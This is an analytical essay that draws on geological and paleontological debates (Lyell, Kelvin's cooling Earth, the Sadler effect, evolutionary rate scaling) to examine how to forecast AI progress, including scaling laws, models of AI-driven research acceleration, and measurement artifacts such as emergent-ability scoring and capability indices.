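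### What only this position predicts

Someone who applies the full theory of punctuated equilibrium to AI should expect progress to slow again after each burst. Gradualists such as Christiano instead expect growth to keep rising gradually and visibly, while Yudkowsky expects a single transition with no return to normal. If the theory holds for AI, extending the trend from a burst will overestimate later progress, and extending the trend from a quiet period will underestimate it.

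On this view, a burst should also begin in a small part of the field, perhaps with one laboratory or one training method, and most systems should stay as they are until the new kind replaces them. The intermediate stages should exist, but only people watching that part of the field would see them, as Eldredge found his mixed trilobites only in New York. Christiano's argument from competition implies that intermediate versions will be on sale to everyone. Yudkowsky grants that there will be precursors, but thinks the last stages may pass too quickly for anyone to use them.

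AI has not yet shown the quiet periods that the theory requires. General measures of AI capability were rising before 2024 and rose faster afterward. If growth on the Epoch index fell back to about 8 points a year while developers kept increasing their spending, that would be the best evidence so far that AI progress comes in bursts.

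## Does a constant law imply a constant rate?

Lyell and his opponents believed that the laws of nature do not change, but they disagreed about whether this implies anything about the speed of geological change. Lyell thought it did. Dresow examines the short history of superstition in the first volume of *Principles of Geology* where Lyell gives his reasoning. People once took eclipses, earthquakes, floods and comets for prodigies, Lyell wrote, and later learned that these depend on "fixed and invariable laws". He concluded that the philosopher eventually accepts "the undeviating uniformity of secondary causes" and rejects old tales that conflict with it.

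Secondary causes, such as rivers and volcanoes, are the particular processes through which laws act. The claim that these causes are uniform is much stronger than the claim that the laws are. Eclipses and floods both obey fixed laws, but astronomers can list the eclipses of the next thousand years, and nobody can list the floods.

Adam Sedgwick, then president of the Geological Society of London, objected to this step in his 1831 address. He admired Lyell's book and accepted reasoning from present causes. A year earlier he had told the society that effects like those of today must always have come from some corresponding power of nature. But he thought Lyell confused the laws of matter with "the mutable results arising from their irregular combination". Gravity acted on Lake Missoula exactly as it acts on the Columbia River today, but the flood was far larger than any flow of the modern river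 because a great deal of water had collected behind a dam that broke.

Put more generally, a law relates quantities to one another, and the rate of a process depends on the values of those quantities as well as on the law:

rate = *f*(conditions).

Even if *f* never changes, the rate changes when the conditions do. Lyell could infer constant rates from constant laws only because he also believed that the Earth's general condition had always been much the same. That belief needed its own evidence, which the constancy of natural law did not provide.

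Gould accused Lyell of hiding the gap between constant laws and constant rates. He compared the claims about rates to Odysseus, who escaped from the Cyclops by clinging to the underside of a sheep. The sheep stood for the principles of method, which every scientist accepted.

Dresow answers that Lyell's contemporaries did distinguish his method from his theory of rates. One early reviewer gave "unqualified acceptance" to the rule that geologists should explain traces of the past by actual causes, and Sedgwick and Murchison accepted the method in print without accepting his theory of rates. Later geologists also made this distinction. In 1895 the American geologist William Morris Davis described uniformitarianism, "reasonably understood", as matching observed effects with causes capable of producing them, rather than as a rigid limit on past rates.

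This evidence refutes Gould's charge as an account of the 1830s. But it comes from leading geologists who wrote about theory, so it is weaker evidence of what students and ordinary field geologists absorbed. If O'Connor and colleagues are right that Bretz's critics confused present causes with present rates, some professionals made the mistake a century later, whether or not they learned it from Lyell.

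### Kelvin's cooling Earth

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, went further than Sedgwick and argued in 1862 that a constant law can make a constant rate impossible. A hot solid that cools by conduction loses heat more and more slowly, because the outer layers cool first and heat from below has farther to travel. The flow of heat through the surface falls in proportion to 1/√*t*, where *t* is the time since cooling began, so an Earth four times as old loses heat half as fast. If this heat drives volcanoes and raises mountains, both processes must have been more vigorous when the Earth was young, so Lyell's steady rates contradict physics.

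Kelvin used the same law to calculate the Earth's age. Temperature rises with depth in mines, and the rise becomes gentler as a planet cools, so its present steepness gives a date:

*t* = *T*² ÷ (π*κG*²).

Here *T* is the Earth's temperature when it began to cool, minus its surface temperature. *G* is the rise in temperature per unit of depth, and *κ* measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Kelvin took *T* as 7,000 degrees Fahrenheit, *G* as one degree for every 50 feet and *κ* as 400 square feet per year. These values give about 98 million years. Because he was unsure of the values, he allowed a range from 20 to 400 million years, which he narrowed in 1897 to between 20 and 40 million.

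Geologists who wanted more time had trouble saying what was wrong with the calculation. In the 1869 address that contains his clock analogy, Huxley compared mathematics to a well-made mill, which can grind as finely as anyone likes but whose flour depends on what goes into it. He was right in principle, but he did not identify which input was wrong.

John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, identified it in 1895. Kelvin had assumed that the Earth is solid and that heat moves through it only by conduction, equally well at every depth. In such a planet, rock 200 kilometers down would still have about 98 percent of its original temperature after 98 million years, so nearly all the escaped heat would have come from a thin outer layer. Perry supposed instead that the interior is partly fluid and can carry heat upward by moving. Heat from the interior then keeps the outer layer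 warm, and the temperature gradient stays steep for much longer. Perry found that the same measurements could fit an age of two or three billion years.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin's main mistake was the one Perry found. Many accounts say instead that the discovery of radioactivity refuted him, because radioactive elements supply heat he did not know about. But adding that heat to a solid Earth would have changed his answer little, since only the heat released near the surface could have escaped in the time available.

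Kelvin was right about the law of heat conduction, and right that the Earth's activity need not be constant. The more useful warning for forecasters is his range of 20 to 400 million years for the Earth's age. It reflected uncertainty about the numbers he put into the formula, but not the possibility that the formula didn't fit the Earth. The true age is more than ten times his upper limit.

### Testing present regularities against the past

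Perry reasoned about the Earth's interior, which nobody could visit. Geologists can sometimes check an assumption more directly, by testing whether a relation that holds today also held in the past. The philosopher of science Meghan Page (2021) considers this kind of test central to modern geology. In Page's view, historical scientists not only apply regularities discovered by others but also use reconstructions of the past to find out how stable those regularities are.

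One of Page's cases is the use of ice cores to study past climates. In present-day Greenland, snow contains a higher proportion of heavy oxygen where the air is warmer, so researchers can estimate past temperatures from the oxygen in ancient ice if they assume that this relation always held. Deep ice also keeps a faint trace of the temperatures at which it formed, and borehole measurements showed that the difference between ice-age and present temperatures in Greenland was about twice as large as the oxygen implied. One likely reason is that a smaller share of the snow fell in winter during the ice age. The physics of oxygen had stayed the same, but the measured relation also depended on the season in which snow fell.

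The past can correct beliefs about the present in the same way. Page's example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. It has been steady for as long as people have measured it, but scientists now suspect that it is unstable, based on reconstructions of its earlier behavior.

Page calls this approach "methodological actualism", which Page defines as the assumption that natural laws are the same at all times and places. Dresow (2023), in *Actualism and Uniformitarianism*, accepts the examples but objects to the definition. Traditional geologists also assumed that laws are constant but did not look for the limits of present regularities, so this assumption cannot be what leads Page's scientists to look for them. Dresow prefers to think of actualism as a practice. In a description Dresow borrows from the historian Naomi Oreskes, geologists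 went to places where they could watch a process at work and compared its effects with the remains of the past. The tests that interest Page are a newer practice that corrects the older one's tendency to overreach.

Dresow's account of the word is better, since belief in constant laws did not protect anyone from misreading the Greenland ice. But the dispute does not undermine Page's main conclusions, including that the present is not always the key to the past. Page also distinguishes laws from calibrations, a distinction that is very useful outside geology. A calibration is a relation that researchers have measured under particular conditions. Because it is not a law, it may hold reliably for decades and still fail when the conditions change.

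### What a scaling law leaves out

The AI field calls some of its calibrations laws. A scaling law for pretraining loss usually has this form:

*L* = *L*∞ + *aC*^(−*α*).

*L* is the loss, and *L*∞ is the part of it that no amount of training can remove, because text is never completely predictable. The rest, *L* − *L*∞, is called the reducible loss. *C* is the effective computing power used in training, which also accounts for better algorithms. Researchers estimate the constants *a* and *α* by fitting the formula to already trained models.

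The formula doesn't include time, so forecasting next year's loss also requires an estimate of how much effective compute developers will use next year. Suppose that *α* is 0.05. If effective compute grows fourfold in a year, the reducible loss is multiplied by 4^(−0.05), or 0.933, a fall of 6.7 percent. If it grows sixteenfold, the factor is 16^(−0.05), or 0.871, a fall of 12.9 percent. Under the same scaling law, the reducible loss therefore takes ten years to halve at the first rate of growth and five at the second. If developers stopped adding compute and improving algorithms, the loss would stop falling, though the scaling law would still hold.

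These growth rates are close to real ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the raw computing power in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance to about a third each year, so effective compute grew more than tenfold a year. Estimates for recent years are uncertain, and the 90 percent interval for annual growth in raw compute from 2022 to 2024 runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. If *α* is 0.05 and algorithms do not improve, reducible loss falls by 2 percent a year at the low end of that interval and 12 percent at the high end.

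A smooth line on a chart of loss against time therefore depends on both the scaling law and a regular pattern of spending. The scaling law might hold for many years, while the spending could change in one budget meeting. So a faster fall in pretraining loss, such as the one METR calculated in November 2026 from figures OpenAI had published, is not by itself evidence that the scaling law has changed.

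The technical part may not be fully stable either. When forecasters include better algorithms in effective compute, they usually assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in 2025, in much the way Page recommends. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that pretraining algorithms had become about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models, but 2.5 times for frontier models. Over five years, these rates compound to gains of about 8-fold and 98-fold. Someone who measured progress on small models and applied the result to large ones would repeat the mistake made with the Greenland ice.

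### When AI does the research

So far the growth of compute and the quality of algorithms have come from outside the formula. If AI systems do AI research, their ability becomes one of the conditions that set the rate. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the standard model, which economists adapted from theories of how new ideas drive growth:

rate of change of *A* = *δN*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*).

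The symbols have the following meanings:

- *A* is AI ability, measured as the amount of research work that one unit of computing power can do.
- *N* is the total amount of research labor, and *δ* is how productive each researcher is.
- *λ*, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If it is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 62 percent.
- *β*, which is greater than 0, measures how much harder new ideas are to find as *A* rises.

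If AI does all the research, then *N* equals *A* multiplied by the computing power that runs the AI researchers, which the model holds fixed. Putting this into the equation and dividing both sides by *A* gives

growth rate of *A* = *kA*^(*λ*−*β*),

where *k* is a constant that combines *δ* with the fixed computing power.

A rise in *A* adds research labor, which speeds up its further growth, but it also uses up easy ideas, which slows that growth down. If *A* rises tenfold and *λ* is 0.7, the additional labor multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.7, or about 5. If *β* is 0.5, the harder ideas that remain divide the rate by about 3.2, so growth is 58 percent faster than before. If *β* is 0.9, they divide it by about 7.9, and growth is 37 percent slower. Growth speeds up only if *λ* is greater than *β*.

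The table shows both cases over time, with an even balance for comparison. All three start at a point where *A* is growing at a rate that would double it every year.

| *λ* − *β* | Growth rate after *A* rises tenfold | Time for the first tenfold rise | Time for the second tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 1.58 times the original | 2.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 0 | Unchanged | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
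| −0.2 | 0.63 times the original | 4.2 years | 6.7 years |

Every row has a constant law, but only the middle row has a constant growth rate. The rows are hard to tell apart early on. After one year, *A* has grown 2.1-fold in the first row, 2.0-fold in the second and 1.9-fold in the third, and most measures of AI could not detect differences that small. A forecaster could fit an exponential trend to any of the rows and see no problem with it for some time.

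Taken literally, the first row implies that *A* reaches infinity after about seven years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. He says the equation exaggerates partly because it treats improvement as continuous, when in fact someone has to design, train and deploy each improved system before it can start on the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Similarly, when a microphone is 30 meters from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return, so the volume climbs in steps.

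If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of steps fit into any period, and *A* stays finite however large each step is. Growth can still be faster than exponential. *A* can reach infinity in a finite time only if the steps keep getting shorter without limit, as in a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In his model, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, the faster computers let them do it again in one year, then in six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Training runs and chip factories have minimum times, so Ord expects any such period to end when developers cannot shorten the loop further. A positive *λ* − *β* implies acceleration, but it does not imply the infinite growth in models like Bostrom's.

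Ord also points out that *A* in this model stands for efficiency, not intelligence. As *A* grows, the AI researchers become more numerous or faster, but their ideas don't get better. A system that also became more intelligent might improve faster than the equation predicts.

### What economists estimate

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out which side of the line AI is on at present. In their model, a one-time gain in AI capability leads to self-sustaining acceleration if

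(return to research) × (research gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and corresponds to *λ*/*β* in the notation above. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, so the ratio is 1. For the last factor, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which AI systems gain about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. The condition then holds if one more point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

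To test whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated, so the true figure should be even lower. They conclude that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration.

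The result depends heavily on the inputs. The gain per point is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues believe it has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be about 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. One estimate in their review has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1, and a gain of about 7 percent per point would be enough. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the same economists call the calibration "very loose". They consider the effect of AI capability on the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

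In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) considers the longer run and finds the odds close to even. Tadepalli objects to models in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. These models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research AI gets out of each unit of compute on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

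Acceleration needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. The condition for efficiency is *λη* > *β*, where *η* is the percentage gain in efficiency from a 1 percent rise in the general level of AI technology. When *η* is 1, this means *λ* − *β* must be positive. Efficiency gains supply more labor, but tasks that only people can do limit how much that labor can raise research output, so capability must improve too. With the values Tadepalli uses, if AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited compute would raise research output no more than about sixfold. If it can do 90 percent of them, the limit is about 370-fold.

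Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that has to exceed 1. The estimate for capability is 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22, based on the growth of METR's time horizons. For efficiency it is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli repeatedly drew the inputs at random from their likely ranges, 49 percent of the draws produced a self-sustaining acceleration. The speed of efficiency gains mattered more than everything else combined. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest gains and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

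Tadepalli's estimate is compatible with the one by Cunningham and colleagues, who ask whether the loop sustains itself now, while people still do much of the research. Tadepalli asks whether it eventually would if recent trends continued. Forecasters can't reliably determine the sign of *λ* − *β* from either estimate.

The 49 percent figure also has the same weakness as Kelvin's range of ages, because it reflects only uncertainty about the inputs to one model. Tadepalli's model covers the compute that runs AI researchers, but explicitly leaves out the compute they would need to run experiments and train new systems. If either of those is a serious bottleneck, the true chance could be well below 49 percent, even if Tadepalli measured everything else carefully.

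### Computing power as a bottleneck

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the feedback loop as a danger but notes that limits on compute or data may slow it. AI research is largely experimental. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Even a million AI researchers would still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

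Training compute could also be a limit, if algorithms keep improving mainly at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 100 and *A* rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles. If *A* then rises from 100 to 1,000, capability does not change at all, because the better algorithms work only in larger training runs. Automated research could produce a burst of progress under this law and then almost none. They also suggest a more hopeful reading of the same evidence. Developers were expecting ever more compute, so they may have looked for algorithms that suit it, and might find other kinds if compute stopped growing.

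A bottleneck can also ease over time. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could support an acceleration even where the research loop alone would not. The economic loop is slower than rewriting software because it requires building data centers.

The crucial quantity is how well extra research labor can make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labor and compute, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much faster their teams would advance with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

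## Is the jump in the process or in the measurements?

When a series jumps, the underlying process may have changed, or the record may be flawed. Geologists and paleontologists have learned to look for missing time, rates measured over unequal time spans, and scales with uneven units. All three flaws also occur in records of AI progress.

### Missing time

Charles Darwin gave a chapter of *On the Origin of Species* (1859) to the imperfection of the geological record. He argued that the record would tend to have gaps at the times when species were changing most. Thick beds full of fossils form mainly where the sea floor is sinking, because the sinking makes room for more sediment. Where the floor is rising, new coasts and shallows appear. Darwin expected new species to evolve in these places, but waves soon wash away any sediment that settles there. He wrote that anyone who rejected his views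 on the geological record would "rightly reject my whole theory".

Missing sediment of the kind Lyell warned about can make slow change look like a sudden jump. Suppose a species of clam grows longer by 1 millimeter every 10,000 years, while sediment builds up by 1 centimeter every 1,000 years. Deposition then stops for 100,000 years. Shells from 1 centimeter below the break and 1 centimeter above it will differ in length by about 10 millimeters. A geologist who overlooks the break will think only 2,000 years separate them and calculate a rate of change about fifty times too high.

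Breaks like this are normal. According to *The emptiness of the stratigraphic record* (2014), the gaps in a sequence of rocks may represent more time than the rocks themselves. Jerolmack and Sadler (2007) point out that the surfaces between beds form while the sea floor is losing sediment or gaining none, so each bed must have built up faster than the long-term average.

In AI, the gaps are the months between model releases. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, answered about 44 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. GPT-4 answered 86 percent correctly in March 2023. GPT-3.5, which came out between them, scored 70 percent. Anyone who compared only GPT-3 and GPT-4 would see a leap. GPT-3.5 corresponds to the Roman city that Lyell imagined between a Greek one and an Italian one.

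Darwin's argument about rising sea floors has a parallel in how developers release models. They choose when to release, often because a model is much better than the last, and may test dozens of intermediate versions without publishing any. If a company released a model after every one-point gain on some index, the public record would show many small steps. If it waited for ten-point gains, the same research would appear as a few large steps. A chart that spaces models evenly by version number adds to the problem because long gaps between releases take up no more room than short ones.

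AI forecasters know when each model was released, so they can tell more easily than geologists whether a large step merely followed a long wait. But they don't know what happened between releases. A gain of ten points in ten months could have come at one point a month or all in the last week, and only the developer's internal test results would show which. Release dates can also mislead when a company holds back a finished model, because outsiders then see its progress late and all at once.

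### Rates over unequal time spans

Dividing each change by the time it took does not fully solve the problem of gaps, because the resulting rate still depends on the duration. *Sediment accumulation rates and bias* (2007), a post on the geology blog Clastic Detritus, describes how simple it seems to measure the thickness of the sediment, divide by the duration, and interpret the result.

In 1981 the geologist Peter Sadler compiled nearly 25,000 measured rates of sediment accumulation. They varied by at least 11 orders of magnitude, largely because researchers had measured them over different time spans. The longer the span, the lower the rate tended to be, a pattern geologists call the Sadler effect. Measurement error and the compaction of buried sediment contributed to it, but Sadler concluded that the main cause was unsteady deposition. Someone who measures deposition at a river mouth during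 one day of flood will find a very high rate. A measurement over 10,000 years includes many floods, but also long periods when nothing settled or the river carried old sediment away.

Sadler also used the effect to estimate how much time is missing. Suppose a certain kind of rock typically accumulates at 1 meter per 1,000 years when geologists measure it over 1,000 years, but at 0.1 meters per 1,000 years when they measure it over a million. Then only about one in ten of the thousand-year intervals in that million years left lasting sediment.

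*Real and Apparent Changes in Sediment Deposition Rates Through Time* shows that if very long pauses are common enough, the measured rate falls in proportion to *T*^(*γ*−1), where *T* is the time span and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how common those pauses are. If *γ* is 0.5, the rate over a million years is a hundred times lower than the rate over 100 years, even if sediment settles at the same speed whenever it is being deposited. Young sediments can also usually be dated more precisely than old ones, so geologists measure them over shorter spans, which can make deposition seem to speed up toward the present. Sadler had to combine rates from many places to see the pattern, but Hagen (2024) notes in *Sediment Accumulation Rates and High-Resolution Age-Depth Models* that precise dating now yields enough rates from a single section of rock.

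The paleontologist Philip Gingerich found a similar pattern in evolution in 1983. He collected rates from laboratory experiments, historical records and fossils, over time spans that varied by seven orders of magnitude, and the shortest spans had the highest rates. He measured the rates in darwins, where one darwin is a change by a factor of *e* (about 2.72) per million years. Selection experiments, which lasted a few years, averaged about 59,000 darwins, while fossil lineages averaged less than 0.1. If 20-gram mice evolved to be heavier at 59,000 darwins for a century, their descendants would weigh about 7 kilograms.

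Gould replied in 1984 that the pattern was a "psychological and mathematical artifact". Harmon, Pennell and colleagues (2021) explain his main argument in *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates*. Paleontologists treat two fossils as ancestor and descendant only if they look fairly similar, so very large changes never enter the data. Very small changes are also scarce, because few people try to measure changes they cannot detect. Suppose all the measured changes lie between 1 percent and a doubling, a 70-fold range on the logarithmic scale used to calculate darwins. If the time spans differ ten-million-fold, dividing change by time will give high rates for short spans almost regardless of how evolution works.

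### What different processes should look like

A simple calculation shows how much of the pattern chance can produce. Suppose that a trait takes one random step every year, up or down with equal probability, and that a typical step has size *s*. Steps in opposite directions partly cancel out, so the typical net change after *T* years is *s*√*T*, which is less than *sT*. The apparent rate is

*s*√*T* ÷ *T* = *s*/√*T*.

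After 100 years, the trait has typically moved ten times as far as in one step, so its apparent rate is a tenth of the one-year rate, even though the process has not slowed down.

Suppose the trait never changes, but each measurement contains an error. Two measurements will differ by about the same amount whether they are one year apart or a hundred, so the apparent rate of change falls in proportion to 1/*T*, where *T* is the time between them.

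| What happens to the trait | Typical measured change over *T* years | Apparent rate | Rate over 100 years compared with one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| It changes steadily in one direction | Grows with *T* | Constant | The same |
| It takes random steps | Grows with √*T* | Falls as 1/√*T* | One-tenth |
| It stays the same, but the measurements contain errors | Does not grow | Falls as 1/*T* | One-hundredth |

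These three cases plot as straight lines on logarithmic axes, with slopes of 0, −½ and −1. Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, checked whether the slope could identify the process, using data from mice that D. S. Falconer had bred for 23 generations. Falconer selected six lines for large size and six for small size, and left six unselected for size. The slopes were −0.24 for the large lines, −0.15 for the small ones and −0.84 for the unselected ones. None of these is exactly 0, −½ or −1, but the slopes did separate directed change from aimless fluctuation.

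Falconer's mice also show how little a single step can reveal. The lines selected for large size grew by an average of 0.11 standard deviations per generation, but the changes in individual generations had a standard deviation of 0.385. If those changes followed a normal curve, size fell in nearly four generations in ten, even though Falconer was selecting for large size throughout.

### The dispute over the cause

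Biologists still disagree about why measured rates of evolution fall as the time span grows. Gingerich thinks evolution really is fast from one generation to the next but stays within narrow limits, so most of the change reverses. Harmon and colleagues think that estimation errors and models that misdescribe evolution both play a part. For example, a model that assumes steady change will give misleading rates if evolution comes in bursts, because some short intervals will fall inside a burst and show very high rates, while long intervals also include the quiet periods. Harmon and colleagues doubt that evolution has simply been speeding up toward the present, because rates from fossils alone follow the same pattern.

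O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, blame errors in the data for nearly all of it. They analyzed five datasets with the formula

rate = *h*/*T* + *mT* + *b*,

where *h*/*T* represents errors that do not depend on time, and the other two terms represent a true rate that may rise or fall steadily. They then paired each amount of change with a time span chosen at random, which should have destroyed any biological pattern. In the largest dataset, with 5,886 observations of body size, the formula explained 86.9 percent of the variation in rates when they fitted it to the real data. When they fitted it to the shuffled data, it still explained 85.6 percent of the variation in the real rates.

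This is strong evidence that the amount of change in that dataset hardly depends on the time span, but weaker evidence that measurement error is the reason, because real stasis would have the same effect. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, simulated a trait that selection keeps near an optimum, and it also produced a slope of about −1 over long time spans. So the slope cannot show whether a species kept returning to the same average or never changed. Researchers would need independent estimates of measurement error to tell these apart.

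De Lisle and Svensson argue that falling rates are nearly inevitable when researchers plot change divided by time against time. They found a slope of −0.83 even for changes in fish within a single generation, which is too short a time for any evolution. The number of fossil lineages gave a slope of only −0.24, so diversity did build up over time. They also report that differences in the spread of time spans account for 99.5 percent of the variation among their six datasets. That figure drops to 39 percent without the body-size data, so it depends heavily on one dataset.

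Researchers also dispute whether the slope changes with the time span. *Three modes of evolution* (2024) puts it at −1 for fossil series and at about −½ over the longest spans. A slope of −1 implies that species change as much in a hundred years as in a hundred thousand. De Lisle and Svensson tested these values on the body-size data and found −1.19 and −0.23 instead.

Both groups of critics suggest simple remedies. De Lisle and Svensson would plot the amount of change against time, without dividing one by the other. O'Meara and Beaulieu would compare only rates that cover equal intervals. They cite a study of bird extinctions that used 100-year windows throughout and, contrary to expectation, did not find the highest rate in the present.

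### A two-month gain and a three-year average

Forecasters can apply the same remedies to AI. Suppose an index of AI ability rises by exactly 12 points a year, and each score has a typical error of 2 points. The difference between two scores then has a typical error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. Over three years the index gains 36 points, give or take 2.8, which is 12 points a year, give or take 1. Over two months the true gain is only 2 points but the error is still 2.8, so the estimated yearly rate is 12 points, give or take 17.

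About one in six two-month gains would therefore suggest a rate above 29 points a year, and someone could announce that progress had more than doubled. People are also more likely to notice the fastest period than a typical one. Three years contain 18 two-month periods, and even with steady progress, the fastest will usually show a rate of about 40 points a year. A fair test would compare the latest two-month gain with earlier ones, or use a new period long enough to make the error small.

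Smaller differences in time span also matter. In a series with no trend, a rate measured over ten months will typically be 2.2 times as high as one measured over four years if the series is a random walk, and 4.8 times as high if it consists only of errors. Measures of AI usually have a strong upward trend, which reduces the distortion. But when a claim of twofold acceleration compares spans this different, forecasters should first estimate how noisy the series is.

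### All-or-nothing scores

Even with exact dates and equal intervals, the choice of measure can make steady change look like a jump. Suppose a clam lineage lengthens steadily over a million years, and specialists call it one species below 50 millimeters and another above that. A chart of the species will show the old one vanishing as the new one appears. Paleontologists call this a pseudoextinction, because no population died out.

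A dispute about language models involved a similar problem. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. For example, GPT-3's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters.

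Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often created the jump. They examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that more than 92 percent of them involved one of two scoring methods. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. Suppose that an answer has ten digits and the model gets each one right with probability *p*. The chance that the whole answer is right is *p*^10:

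| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

If only fully correct answers count, a model that improves steadily on single digits will seem unable to do arithmetic for a long time and then seem to learn it quickly. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured how much of each answer GPT-3 got wrong, its arithmetic improved smoothly as the model got larger. They also made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough score.

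Wei answered that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has little use for partial credit when the model says 37. This is a good reply about usefulness, because a program with one wrong line may not run, so users may get nothing from a model until it is nearly perfect. But Schaeffer and colleagues were right about prediction, because a score that gives partial credit can provide warning years before a strict score rises. Their result therefore weakens the claim that new abilities are unpredictable, but not Yudkowsky's argument that smooth improvement can have abrupt effects.

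Work since 2025 suggests that some jumps are real for individual models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many copies of small models, varying only the random starting conditions. On some tasks the copies split into two groups, one that learned the general rule and one that did not. As the models got larger, the share of successful copies rose gradually. A researcher who trains only one model of each size could therefore see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on luck. Developers can rarely afford to train a frontier model twice, so they cannot easily find out how much of a jump was chance.

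Long tasks amplify small improvements even more than ten-digit answers do. Sinha, Arun and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), start from a model that completes each step of a task with probability *p*. If its errors are independent, it has an even chance of completing

ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p*

steps in a row. That is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 percent. A gain of less than one percentage point on single steps makes the task ten times longer. In their experiments, however, errors were not independent. Models made more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes were in front of them, so the formula is only a starting point.

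### Capability indices and their units

The same improvement can raise accuracy per step by less than a percentage point and increase task length tenfold. Biologists had a milder version of this problem. When animals evolve to be 1 percent larger in every dimension, they become about 3 percent heavier, so in darwins their weight evolves about three times as fast as their length. Gingerich prefers the haldane, which measures change in standard deviations of the population per generation. Since weight also varies about three times as much among individuals, weight and length give the same rate in haldanes. The unit makes biological sense because natural selection works on the variation within a population.

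AI capability has no such unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from a model of the form

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the AI system's ability, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. If *α* is 1, then going from 50 to 73 percent counts as one unit of ability, and so does going from 73 to 88 percent or from 88 to 95. These steps are equal because the chosen curve makes them equal. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and rank the systems in nearly the same order, but put different distances between them. The index is therefore better evidence that one system is more capable than another than of how much more capable it is.

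Time horizons use a familiar unit, but an hour of human work may not always represent the same amount of ability. METR estimated a 50 percent time horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, the gain of 426 is larger than the 293 that all earlier AI research had achieved. The same gain is 1.3 doublings, about the same as going from 10 minutes to 25. Most people would find the second description more believable, though the data don't establish that it is the right one. The claim that AI progress is exponential depends in part on the choice between these two scales.

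Changes of slope are somewhat harder to attribute to measurement, because a smooth change of scale bends the whole curve and does not put a sharp bend at one date. But a measure assembled from different parts can produce a sharp bend, and this may have affected the acceleration of 2024. The growth rate of the Epoch index nearly doubled that April, and METR's time horizons also began to lengthen faster that year. Around the same time, many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multistep reasoning came into use, just as developers began training models specifically to reason. METR's test suite also combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and AI systems were moving from the first set to the second.

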